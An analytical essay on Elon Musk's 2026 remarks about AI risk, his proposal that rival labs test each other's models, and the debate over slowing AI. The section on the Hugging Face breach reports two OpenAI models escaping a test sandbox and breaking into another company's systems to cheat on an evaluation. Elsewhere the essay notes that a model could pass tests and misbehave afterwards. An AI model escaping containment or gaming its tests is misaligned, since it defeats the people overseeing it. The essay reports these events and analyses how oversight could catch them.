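That transcript does not name the speakers. The one in *Elon Musk on AI* attributes the sentence beginning with "Yes" to Musk but wrongly attributes the remark about minimising the probability to Minton Beddoes. The speaker must be Musk, because the same speech then describes creating OpenAI as a counterweight to Google.

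The "Yes" could mean that he would board the rocket, or that he accepted the comparison and wanted to change it. The rest of the sentence fits the second reading at least as well. Two reports gave only the first. Wallstreetcn left out the middle of the answer, so that Musk says yes and then talks about reducing the risk, and its headline describes him as enjoying the ride on a rocket with a 20 percent chance of exploding. *馬斯克:AI浪潮無法阻擋,中國終將領跑* (2026), on the Taiwanese financial site cnyes, prints "Yes, I would get on" in what it presents as the original English transcript, but those words are not in the full interview.

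By supposing that nobody can do anything, Musk replaced the question of what to do with the question of how to feel. He runs a frontier AI company, so he is more like a rocket engineer than a passenger locked into the rocket. The passenger can only decide how to feel and may as well enjoy the ride, but SpaceX's engineers postpone a launch when they find a fault. Musk half accepts that he can act, because only someone who can still act can minimise the probability of a bad outcome.

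### A stop button and the road to abundance

Before he talked about the universe, Musk had repeated his familiar view that he saw no way to stop the momentum of AI and robots. He then went further, saying that at times he thought "perhaps even if there was a stop button, we probably shouldn't press it". When Minton Beddoes suggested that he had decided to hope for the best, he agreed: "Let's enjoy the ride, is my philosophy at this point."

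On the day he launched xAI in 2023, he had said he would press pause if he could, and in December 2025 he had said he would certainly slow AI down. A person could oppose stopping AI and still want to pause or slow it, and he hedged the remark three times, with "at times", "perhaps" and "probably". Still, he had until then presented continued progress as something he regretted and could not prevent, and he was now suggesting that it might be the right choice even for someone who could stop it.

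He also played down his earlier position. When reminded that he had asked for a slowdown in 2023, he said he had been one of about 500 people who signed "that thing". The pause letter had far more signatures, and his was among the most famous.

Musk said he had created OpenAI as a counterweight to Google, that Anthropic's founders had then left OpenAI, and that Anthropic was now the leader. "It seems like my actions have really accelerated AI," he said, which he had not intended. This admission counts against his case for taking part. He concluded that "all roads lead to acceleration" and that one could be sad about it or "join the club".

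A year earlier Musk had told Tan that AI was happening whether he took part or not. If founding one laboratory sped up the whole field, then one person can change the pace, and Musk probably changed it again by founding another in 2023. The history he described is evidence that starting AI companies accelerates AI, but it does not show that staying out of the industry would have had the same effect.

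Musk's reason for not pressing the stop button was that "the most likely outcome is incredible abundance for all". That argument works only if the abundance is very large, and Musk predicted enough that "money won't matter in 2036". The Economist's *Elon Musk gives future-gazing vision for humanity* says his optimism "conveniently serves his own interests". That self-interest is a reason to check the forecast, though he also warned of annihilation while xAI was raising money.

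Lila Ibrahim, Google DeepMind's chief AI readiness officer, disputed the forecast in August, telling Royle that AI is changing too quickly for anyone to foresee what the world will look like. She doesn't consider extinction less likely than Musk does, although the headline says she disagrees with his predictions. She signed the 2023 statement on extinction risk, which Musk did not. When Royle asked about the odds, she gave the same answer Musk had given two weeks before, that they are "not zero", and said anything more precise would be guessing.

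She therefore disagrees with Musk about the expected benefits of AI. If nobody can say what 2036 will look like, nobody can be confident that the benefits are big enough to justify the danger, and Musk's reason for not pressing the button becomes much weaker. Given her uncertainty, Ibrahim said it would be irresponsible for AI companies to repeat the mistake of investors in the internet and social media, who had not talked about the risks as they should have.

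### How peer review would work

Musk did have a plan for reducing the danger. The week before, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had proposed that the US government set up a self-regulatory body through which the industry would test its own models. Musk had talked to him for a few hours before he published it, and had suggested something quicker to start with. In the interview he described it in pieces, which fit together like this:

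1. The leading AI companies hold an informal call every week or two, or at least every few weeks, to discuss safety and security.
2. Before a company releases a model far more intelligent than anything available, it gives its competitors a week or two to test it. They send it questions and tasks over the internet but do not receive the model itself.
3. The competitors report any dangers they find, and can say that the release should wait.
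4. If they consider the model very dangerous, they inform the government. If its developer does nothing about the danger, they ask the government to step in and limit the release.

Musk wanted Chinese companies to take part, with the Chinese government acting on their models and the US government acting on American ones. He also wanted the arrangement to begin at once. When Minton Beddoes mentioned people who thought some system had to be in place within six months, he replied that six months was a long time.

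Musk wanted to rely on competitors because, he said, they know what to look for and "have an incentive to keep the others honest", whereas officials without deep technical understanding find it "quite difficult" to judge whether a model is safe to release. His example was Mythos, an Anthropic model unusually good at finding security flaws. The US government had used the threat of export controls to hold back its wide release. According to Musk, it was Amazon, rather than any official, that had discovered the danger and called the White House.

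If that account is right, it shows that a company can spot a danger and a government will listen. It is weaker evidence for peer review between rivals, because Amazon is one of Anthropic's largest investors as well as a competitor. Anthropic had also already warned about its own model, whereas peer review has to work when a developer says its model is fine. *Musk says frontier AI models should face peer review from rival labs* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that Anthropic at first refused to release Mythos publicly because of this ability, and Musk teased Dario Amodei for calling the model terrifying and then releasing it.

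Musk's other comparison was with the Motion Picture Association, the American film industry's trade body, which rates films by their suitability for children. *Elon Musk & Gwynne Shotwell on AI Risks and Peer Review* (SmokingJoe, 2026) reports that he used it again on the *All-In* podcast in September. The film studios did regulate themselves, and they introduced the ratings in 1968 partly to keep government censors away. But a board of parents decides the ratings, not rival studios, and a wrong rating does little harm. Unlike a film, which is the same at every showing, a model can also behave well for a week of tests and badly afterwards.

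### From a referee to the players

In 2023 Musk had compared AI regulation to refereeing, saying that sports are better with a referee. Under his new proposal, the laboratories would review each other and bring in an official only if one of them refused to accept the others' judgment.

| | The referee, 2023 | Peer review, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who checks | An independent body, perhaps a federal agency | Competing AI companies |
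| How they check | Not settled, beginning with "insight" | Tests of the model before release |
| Who acts on a danger | The referee could at least warn the public | The developer first, then a government |
| When it could start | After study and consultation | Immediately |
| China | Essential | Chinese companies review and undergo review |

The peer review plan is an improvement in some ways. Reviewers would run a model instead of reading its files, and Musk had told Rishi Sunak that the files reveal little. They would also start much sooner than an agency that Congress first had to create. Musk said the government should still have the power to hold back a dangerous model.

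But under peer review, the public loses its own source of information. The referee was meant to act in the public's interest and to understand the technology well enough to warn people. Without a referee, a government learns of a danger when the companies decide to tell it. Musk's complaint that officials lack expertise is often fair, but a government can hire experts. Sunak had told him in 2023 that Britain was building an institute to test models before release. In June 2026 President Trump signed an order asking companies to voluntarily let the government examine unreleased models, and Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that OpenAI previewed the abilities of GPT-5.6 Sol for officials before launching it. OpenAI added that it did not expect this to become normal practice. That reluctance is an argument for making such previews compulsory, and Musk did not discuss it.

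### Would rivals tell the truth?

Musk was confident that competitors would not hesitate to point out a danger. They might also exaggerate what they find, because delaying a rival's best model for a month could be worth a great deal of money.

Silence about real problems is probably a greater risk than false alarms, because every reviewer will soon be under review. Suppose five companies take part, and a delay costs the delayed company an amount L in lost business, which the other four pick up in equal shares. A company that reports a problem then gains L/4, but loses L if the delayed company takes revenge by holding up its next model. If the probability of revenge is r, reporting pays only if L/4 is greater than rL, so r must be less than one in four. The figures are invented, but in general all the rivals share the gain from reporting, while only the company that reported faces retaliation.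 Fear of revenge would therefore discourage true alarms as much as false ones.

Companies would also hesitate to set a standard they could not meet themselves. A laboratory that declares a competitor's model too good at hacking will find it hard to release an equally skilled one two months later. Peer review may therefore work best against one company's careless mistake and worst against a danger that all the leading models share, which is the kind Musk has mostly warned about.

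Rivals can check each other honestly when an accident at one firm would hurt them all. After the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, American nuclear operators founded an institute that sends teams, including staff from other companies, to inspect each plant. The operators had good reason to be strict because another accident anywhere could have closed every plant. This is a better precedent for Musk than film ratings. But most of those operators sold electricity in different regions and had little to gain from a competitor's delay, and a federal regulator also inspected the plants.

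Musk wanted reviews for models far more intelligent than anything that exists, and in the same interview he said that Anthropic's Fable was "clearly the smartest model". On a strict reading, the next review would cover Anthropic's successor to Fable, and a new version of Grok, made by Musk's own company xAI, would not be reviewed until Grok took the lead. At other times he spoke of reviewing "a new model", without that threshold. Reviewing every new model would be fairer but much more work. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI had all released models in the month before the interview, and at that rate each would have to test three rivals' models every month, spending a week or two on each.

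### Secrets and private calls

Minton Beddoes asked whether Sam Altman would simply assume that Musk wanted to steal his ideas. Musk answered that laboratories would let others test their models without handing them over, and that a week would be enough.

Allowing reviewers only to send questions to a model protects its files, which are the most valuable secret. A week of testing still tells competitors what the model can do and when it will come out, and they could use its answers to train their own models. The restriction also prevents reviewers from looking inside the model for signs of deception, although Musk had told Patel in February that xAI was building tools for that purpose. More access would help reviewers find more dangers, but it would also reveal more secrets to them.

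Including China makes the dilemma harder. Musk thought there was a good chance that Chinese companies would lead the field at some point, and he said that only the American and Chinese governments had the power to act. A plan that left China out would soon miss some of the best models. But if Anthropic built a model that was dangerous because it could break into computer systems, under the plan it would give Chinese companies access for a week or two before anyone had decided whether the model was safe to release. American officials had just threatened export controls to limit the spread of Mythos, and they would probably not allow this. Each country's companies could review one another's models first, but Musk did not suggest that.

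Regular private calls between the biggest companies in an industry also pose a risk to competition. American antitrust law generally forbids competitors to agree to hold back products, though it leaves room for genuine safety standards, and a call about whose model should wait comes close to such an agreement. The same five companies could also decide that a newcomer's model was unsafe. A comment at the end of the cnyes article calls the scheme a "black-box" alliance that would wall off the technology from everyone but its members. *马斯克与《经济学人》主编谈了90分钟* (席, 2026), a commentary on the Chinese site Huxiu, objects that mutual checks suffer from conflicts of interest and barriers to information, and calls for governments, researchers and the public to take part. Publishing the reviewers' findings would meet some of these objections and make it harder for companies to review each other leniently.

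Minton Beddoes asked why the companies had not already done this, since there were only about five of them. Musk said he had suggested it to Hassabis and supposed he would talk to Amodei too. He said he was "not a fan" of Altman, but "if we have to talk, we'll talk".

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI were already sharing information about threats and weaknesses through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body to which xAI does not belong. Musk's first step is close to what they were doing without him. His second would be new, because the forum's members do not show each other unreleased models. He could have begun the second step without anyone's agreement by offering the next version of Grok to Anthropic and Google for a week. This would have required little of xAI and shown whether the reviews found anything.

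### The breach at Hugging Face

On 21 July, the day after the recording, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had hacked their way out of a sandbox, a sealed environment for testing software with no direct internet access, and then into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for other developers. OpenAI said the models had done this to cheat on an internal test. Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of Hugging Face, called the attack a "wake-up call".

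Musk did not know about the breach when he gave his advice to enjoy the ride, but the timing made the advice look worse than it was. The News International's *Musk says 'enjoy the ride' on AI, hours before control crisis* (2026) places the interview's publication hours before the disclosure, but The Economist published it two days after the disclosure. On 22 July, Musk replied "We are in the Singularity" to a post that listed the breach among several recent advances in AI. The term usually refers to a point after which AI changes the world too fast for people to predict or control.

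The breach supports Musk's general worry, though escaping from a sandbox is a long way from taking control of a civilization. The models escaped from an enclosure their makers had built to hold them, years before the date he had given for the loss of human control. They did it to get a better score, without hostility to people.

The incident also exposes a gap in peer review. Musk's competitors would test a model in the last week or two before its release, but these models did their damage while OpenAI was still testing them. The regular calls might have helped if OpenAI had warned the others quickly, but it could not have done so before it noticed the incident. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), a lawsuit that several non-profits filed in November against OpenAI, SpaceX's AI companies and others, alleges that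 hundreds of AI agents took part and that OpenAI discovered the incident only days later.

Musk told Minton Beddoes that Anthropic had probably had Mythos ready in February, and that it "certainly" now had something much better, which it could release at any time. If he is right, companies have their most capable models for months before any competitor would see them. Although Musk did not draw this conclusion, reviewers would have to start when a company first runs a powerful new model, and inspect the sandbox as well, to cover those months.

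## Support for slowing AI down, September to December 2026

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed the breach at Hugging Face, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI laboratories published the statement "Pacing the Frontier". Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, names Dario Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta among the signatories, but nobody from xAI. The signatories wanted the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing, which means deliberately slowing the growth of AI capabilities so that safety work can catch up. They did not yet ask any company to slow down. They were especially worried about AI systems that design their own successors faster than anyone can understand or control.

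Amodei went further on 12 September in an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier". He wanted AI companies to slow down immediately, though not to stop. According to Gulf News' *Anthropic boss calls for AI slowdown, Altman and Musk agree*, he warned that in six to twelve months a swarm of AI agents like those behind the Hugging Face breach might be capable of "taking over the entire internet".

He proposed three steps. First, each leading laboratory would let outside evaluators check its safety practices, with the same access as its employees. Second, companies in democratic countries would coordinate on safety, and he wanted the US government to waive antitrust law so that they could. Third, there would eventually be a global agreement that included China. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step, regardless of what its rivals did.

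### "Dario is right"

Musk replied "Dario is right" on X within hours. Sam Altman wrote that he agreed "we need to pace the frontier", called the outside evaluators a great idea and promised that OpenAI would "do the same". In *Sam Altman and Elon Musk back Dario Amodei's call to slow down*, Wheatley (2026) calls this a rare moment of public agreement among the heads of three fierce competitors.

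In his endorsement, Altman named the claim he agreed with and made a promise that outsiders could later check. Musk did neither, so his "right" could refer to the danger, the need to slow down, the three steps or all of these in Amodei's essay of about 3,900 words.

The Paper (2026), a Shanghai news outlet, reports that Musk later clarified his post, saying he agreed that AI posed serious safety risks but did not accept Amodei's whole package of slower development and regulation. He may still have accepted part of it. The Paper does not quote his words or say when he wrote them, so the clarification is less certain than the original post. But it is believable, because Musk was promoting a different plan, peer review between laboratories, and was still promoting it two days later.

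Neither the reports of Musk's reply nor the accounts of his interviews that autumn mention any commitment by him or xAI to admit evaluators, delay a model or train more slowly.

In February Musk had dismissed safety departments as powerless bodies that companies set up to reassure outsiders, and he may have expected the same of evaluators who worked inside a laboratory. He also thought competitors had the strongest incentive to find faults. These views would explain why he preferred his own plan, but he could have accepted the evaluators as well. Evaluators with an employee's access can follow a model from the start of its training, including the months before any rival would see it under Musk's plan.

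### The president's answer

President Trump rejected the idea of a slowdown the next day. In *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*, Stanciuc (2026) reports that Trump said the United States was ahead of China and that "whoever wins with AI wins". He accepted that "we can put guardrails", but blamed "negative forces" for raising dangers that he said would not happen. On 14 September he called the idea a "sick conspiracy" and wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president.

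Three days later, Grech (2026) complained in *Dario Is Right* that neither Musk nor Altman had defended the position they had just endorsed. Grech, who writes about political manipulation, thinks Musk's three words required no sacrifice and calls the two men's silence cowardice. He contrasts them with Amodei, whose company had already lost federal business after refusing to let the Pentagon use its models for mass surveillance and autonomous weapons.

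Grech is right that Musk's endorsement required little of him, but "silence" is not quite accurate. Musk spoke about the dangers of AI at a conference on 14 September, the day of Trump's post, and said that people should believe the companies' warnings. That contradicts the president's view that the dangers will not happen. But in the accounts of his remarks, Musk does not mention Trump or defend slowing down, the part of Amodei's position that Trump had attacked.

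Fear of the president also doesn't fully explain Musk's silence. *Musk tells Isaacson "AI and robots" will need to fix deficit* (Allen, 2026) reports that in October Musk publicly blamed Trump, among others, for failing to cut federal spending, and said that the president "likes to be liked". If Musk was willing to say that, he could have defended a slowdown. Perhaps he kept quiet because he had never supported Amodei's plan as firmly as the headlines suggested. He may also have judged that a quarrel over AI would hurt him more than one over the budget, because Washington can hold back a company's models.

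### "We will all die"

The conference was the All-In Summit in Los Angeles, held by the hosts of the All-In podcast. When someone there raised the fear that AI could end humanity, Musk answered that he did not want to disappoint anyone, but that we will all die one day anyway. This wording is translated from a Turkish report, Topçu (2026), *Elon Musk'tan "yapay zeka" açıklaması*, so his exact English words may have been a little different. TRT Haber's *Elon Musk'tan yapay zeka tehdidine esprili yanıt*, which relies on a Turkish news agency, also treats the answer as a joke.

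He had made much the same joke in July, when he told Zanny Minton Beddoes that everyone is dead in the long run. As an argument, it fails because every person alive today can die without humanity going extinct. Everyone alive in 1850 has died, but they left children, languages and unfinished work behind, and there are now more people than ever. Extinction would end all of that too. Still, it would be unfair to treat a joke as his considered view, particularly since he made a serious proposal at the same event.

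Musk again proposed peer review, in which AI companies would test each other's models. He said that companies now graded their own homework, and that with peer review "you would at least have competitors grading your homework and raising the alarm". According to International Business Times' *AI's Biggest Companies Are Calling For A Slowdown* (2026), he wanted the tests to cover whether a model could help someone build biological or nuclear weapons, and whether it deliberately deceived people. He named xAI among the companies whose models rivals should test, along with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and "three or four" Chinese developers. This is the nearest he came to a commitment, but he was describing what all the companies should do and did not offer to submit xAI's models for testing first.

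The plan would do little to pace AI development, although International Business Times presents it as one of several measures for doing so. A week of testing delays a model's release by a week, or longer if the testers find something, but the developer can spend that time training the next model. Amodei wanted capabilities themselves to grow more slowly, including those of unreleased models.

Musk also mocked OpenAI and Anthropic. According to The Paper, he said they told people there was a 10 percent chance of their technology destroying humanity, and then asked investors how many shares they would like. He compared this to a mad game of four-dimensional chess. The Paper cites a Reuters report that Anthropic was planning a stock market listing that might raise as much as $100 billion. But Altman had said that OpenAI would not go public in 2026, and had given safety as one reason. The 10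 percent figure resembles an estimate by Evan Hubinger at Anthropic, which was his own and not the company's.

The joke applies at least as well to Musk. He had given a 10 to 20 percent estimate himself, and SpaceX, which included xAI, had sold shares to the public earlier that year. An investor can rationally buy such shares at a discount of about 10 percent to account for a one-in-ten chance that everyone dies and the company is worth nothing. The main problem is moral, because the money funds faster development of something that the seller believes could kill people who never bought a share.

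### The interview with Walter Isaacson

Walter Isaacson, who published a biography of Musk in 2023, interviewed him for the first episode of his podcast *The Builders*, which came out on 20 October. The Chinese technology site TMTPost (2026) dates it to 23 October, but that must be wrong because the Russian news site Vesti (2026) quoted the episode on 21 October.

Isaacson asked how Musk could see AI as an existential threat and still build it. Musk answered, as he had since 2025, that he could not stop AI and would rather be a participant than a spectator. Translated reports differ on the details, and another Chinese version, on Huxiu (2026), is so heavily edited that it changes how Musk sounds. The table gives the main points in English.

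| Subject | TMTPost | Huxiu | Vesti |
|---|---|---|---|
| The danger | Some probability that AI is an existential threat | The probability still exists, and he has never denied it | Some probability that it could threaten humanity's existence |
| Stopping it | He has no way to stop it | No individual can halt the global race unilaterally | He can do nothing to stop it |
| Why he takes part | Much more interesting than watching, and perhaps a chance to steer AI | More meaningful, and perhaps a practical means of correcting AI | Not quoted |
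| How a superintelligence would see people | It very probably would not care about us | It might not care about ruling us | Not quoted |

TMTPost's Chinese translation and Vesti's Russian translation agree closely on the first two points, so their wording is probably near the original. Only Huxiu includes the word "unilaterally". The word matters because saying that no one can stop AI alone leaves open that people could stop it together, whereas "I can't do anything to stop it" does not. Since the word may be an editor's addition, it would be a mistake to base an interpretation of Musk on it.

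The wording in the last row also matters, because it affects whether Musk contradicted himself. He told Isaacson that he would most want an AI to be truth-seeking and curious. He retold the story of HAL 9000 as a warning against making AI lie, and said that a curious AI would want to help humanity along to see what becomes of it. But in TMTPost's version, he then said that an AI thousands or millions of times smarter than people very probably would not care about them, much as people leave chimpanzees in the jungle to get on with their lives. That contradicts his earlier claim, since an AI curious enough about humanity to foster it would have to care about it to some degree. Huxiu's version has no such contradiction, because an AI could be fascinated by people and have no wish to govern them.

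If TMTPost is closer here too, Musk may have been describing two different AIs, the one he hopes someone will build and the one he expects. An AI's indifference would not by itself protect people. People who clear a forest rarely mean to harm chimpanzees, but the chimpanzees still lose their home.

Musk again called it ironic that OpenAI, and then Anthropic, had sped AI up. He also said that he had supplied Anthropic with computing power it badly needed. Before agreeing, he had met its team to see whether anyone set off his "evil detector", which he admitted was not very accurate, and nobody had. The deal was a friendly gesture towards a company he trusted more than OpenAI, but it did little to slow AI down. A laboratory can choose to use extra computing power to train larger models or to run more safety experiments.

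Musk had made little progress on peer review. In July he had said he supposed he would talk to Amodei about it, and in October he was still considering it, according to TMTPost. He thought talking to Altman was now impossible, though in July he had been prepared to do it. Huxiu also reported that he doubted OpenAI could take part. A scheme without OpenAI would leave out one of the few companies whose models most need checking, and the one whose models had broken into Hugging Face.

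Huxiu's summary of the conversation includes another worry but doesn't make clear whether it was Musk's or Isaacson's. If AI learns from text full of stories in which intelligent machines destroy humanity, a superintelligence might adopt the hostile attitudes in them, so people should tell more hopeful stories. Musk's own warnings since 2014 are part of that text. But leaving them out of what AI learns from would conflict with the rest of his plan, because an AI that sought the truth would need to know about the dangers.

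### A slower ride, but not alone

Musk's statements on AI in 2026 seem to contradict each other. In July he advised people to "enjoy the ride" and doubted that anyone should press a stop button. On 12 August, Terzo (2026), in *SpaceX Just Unveiled Grok 4.6*, reported that he was calling his company's newest model "objectively #1". Later that month he was still explaining why the company had to build powerful AI before others did, though Landymore (2026), in *Elon Musk Just Said Something About AI That's Literally Incomprehensible*, could make no sense of his reason. Then he endorsed an essay that called for slowing down. In October he told Isaacson that he should have "gone back and focused on AI a little sooner" instead of staying so long in Washington, and that the national debt could be solved only "with AI and robots".

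This conflict is smaller than it looks. Amodei had not asked anyone to stop, so Musk could back him without supporting a stop. If The Paper is right about what Musk meant, the conflict is smaller still, because he was agreeing about the danger, which he had never denied.

Most of his statements fit the reading that he would accept a slowdown that bound everyone but would not slow down alone. He told the governors in 2017 that a company in a race cannot slow down by itself, and experts told Nolan the same about today's laboratories. In July 2026 he publicly endorsed Demis Hassabis's proposal for an American standards body that would test all frontier models before release, according to Webull's *Elon Musk Just Agreed With Google*.

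Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes this kind of situation. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better for itself by refusing to cooperate, and both end up worse off. Suppose two laboratories each choose to slow down or to race, and score the results as follows:

| | Rival slows down | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **You slow down** | 3 for you, 3 for the rival | 1 for you, 4 for the rival |
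| **You race** | 4 for you, 1 for the rival | 2 for you, 2 for the rival |

Each side scores one point more by racing, whatever the other does, so both race and score 2, although both would prefer the 3 they would each get if both slowed down. Someone in that position can sincerely want everyone to slow down and still refuse to go first. Only a verifiable, enforceable agreement will change the result, which is why "Pacing the Frontier" calls for governments to help develop the tools for one.

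But the scores make sense only if winning the race benefits the winner. If racing ahead of a cautious rival could still kill everyone, the 4 may be worth only 2. Each laboratory would then prefer to slow down if it trusted the other to do the same, and would race only out of distrust. Public statements would help by building trust, even if they were easy to make. Grech's complaint that the three words are easy to say is strongest if the companies would break an agreement whenever they could, and weaker if they are mainly afraid of one another. Someone who puts the risk of extinction at 10 to 20 percent has good reason to use the lower score.

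In either game, though, a promise that outsiders can check is worth much more than general agreement, and Musk had an unusually good opportunity to make one. In 2023 he had said he never expected anyone to agree to a pause, but by the evening of 12 September 2026 his two main American rivals had publicly agreed to pace AI. He could now have offered to slow down if they did, which he had not done in 2025.

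Letting in outside evaluators would have been even easier. Evaluators take up engineers' time and might leak secrets, but admitting them does not require a company to train its models more slowly, so fear of falling behind is a poor reason to refuse. Both rivals had already promised to let them in.

Musk could reply that the agreement was less than it seemed, because the president opposed it, Chinese companies had not joined, and American companies could not safely coordinate without the antitrust waiver that Amodei wanted. Those are serious obstacles to a general slowdown, but they did not prevent him from making a conditional offer, and his refusal to deal with Altman added another obstacle. The collective reading, on which he would have accepted a general slowdown, makes his beliefs consistent, but he did very little that autumn to bring one about.

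### "All, or almost all"

Musk returned to the subject on 1 December in the first episode of *God Coded*, a podcast from the American magazine *Tablet*. RIA Novosti (2026), the Russian state news agency, quotes him in translation. He said that civilization was at its highest point, at least in technology, and still rising steeply, but that a great natural disaster or a world war was always possible. He said that a global thermonuclear war would set humanity back a bit, and that something might go wrong with a "super superintelligence" and it might kill all of us, or almost all. He put the probability of that at "not zero", the phrase he had used in May 2023 and July 2026.

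Killing "almost all" people is different from extinction, since survivors could rebuild. The philosopher Derek Parfit argued in 1984 that the difference between a nuclear war that kills 99 percent of people and one that kills everyone is far greater than the difference between peace and a war that kills 99 percent. Musk gave a single estimate, "not zero", for both cases, which left it unclear how likely he thought extinction was.

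Musk was mainly interested in how soon people could leave Earth. He hoped that humanity would extend consciousness to other planets and solar systems while it had the chance, rather than fall back and wait thousands of years for the next high point. A settlement on Mars that could grow its own food and make its own spare parts would be good protection against an asteroid or a nuclear war, but poor protection against a hostile superintelligence, which could follow people there using the rockets and robots that his own companies are building. The settlement would probably also come too late, since in July he had expected AI to surpass all human intelligence combined in about five years.
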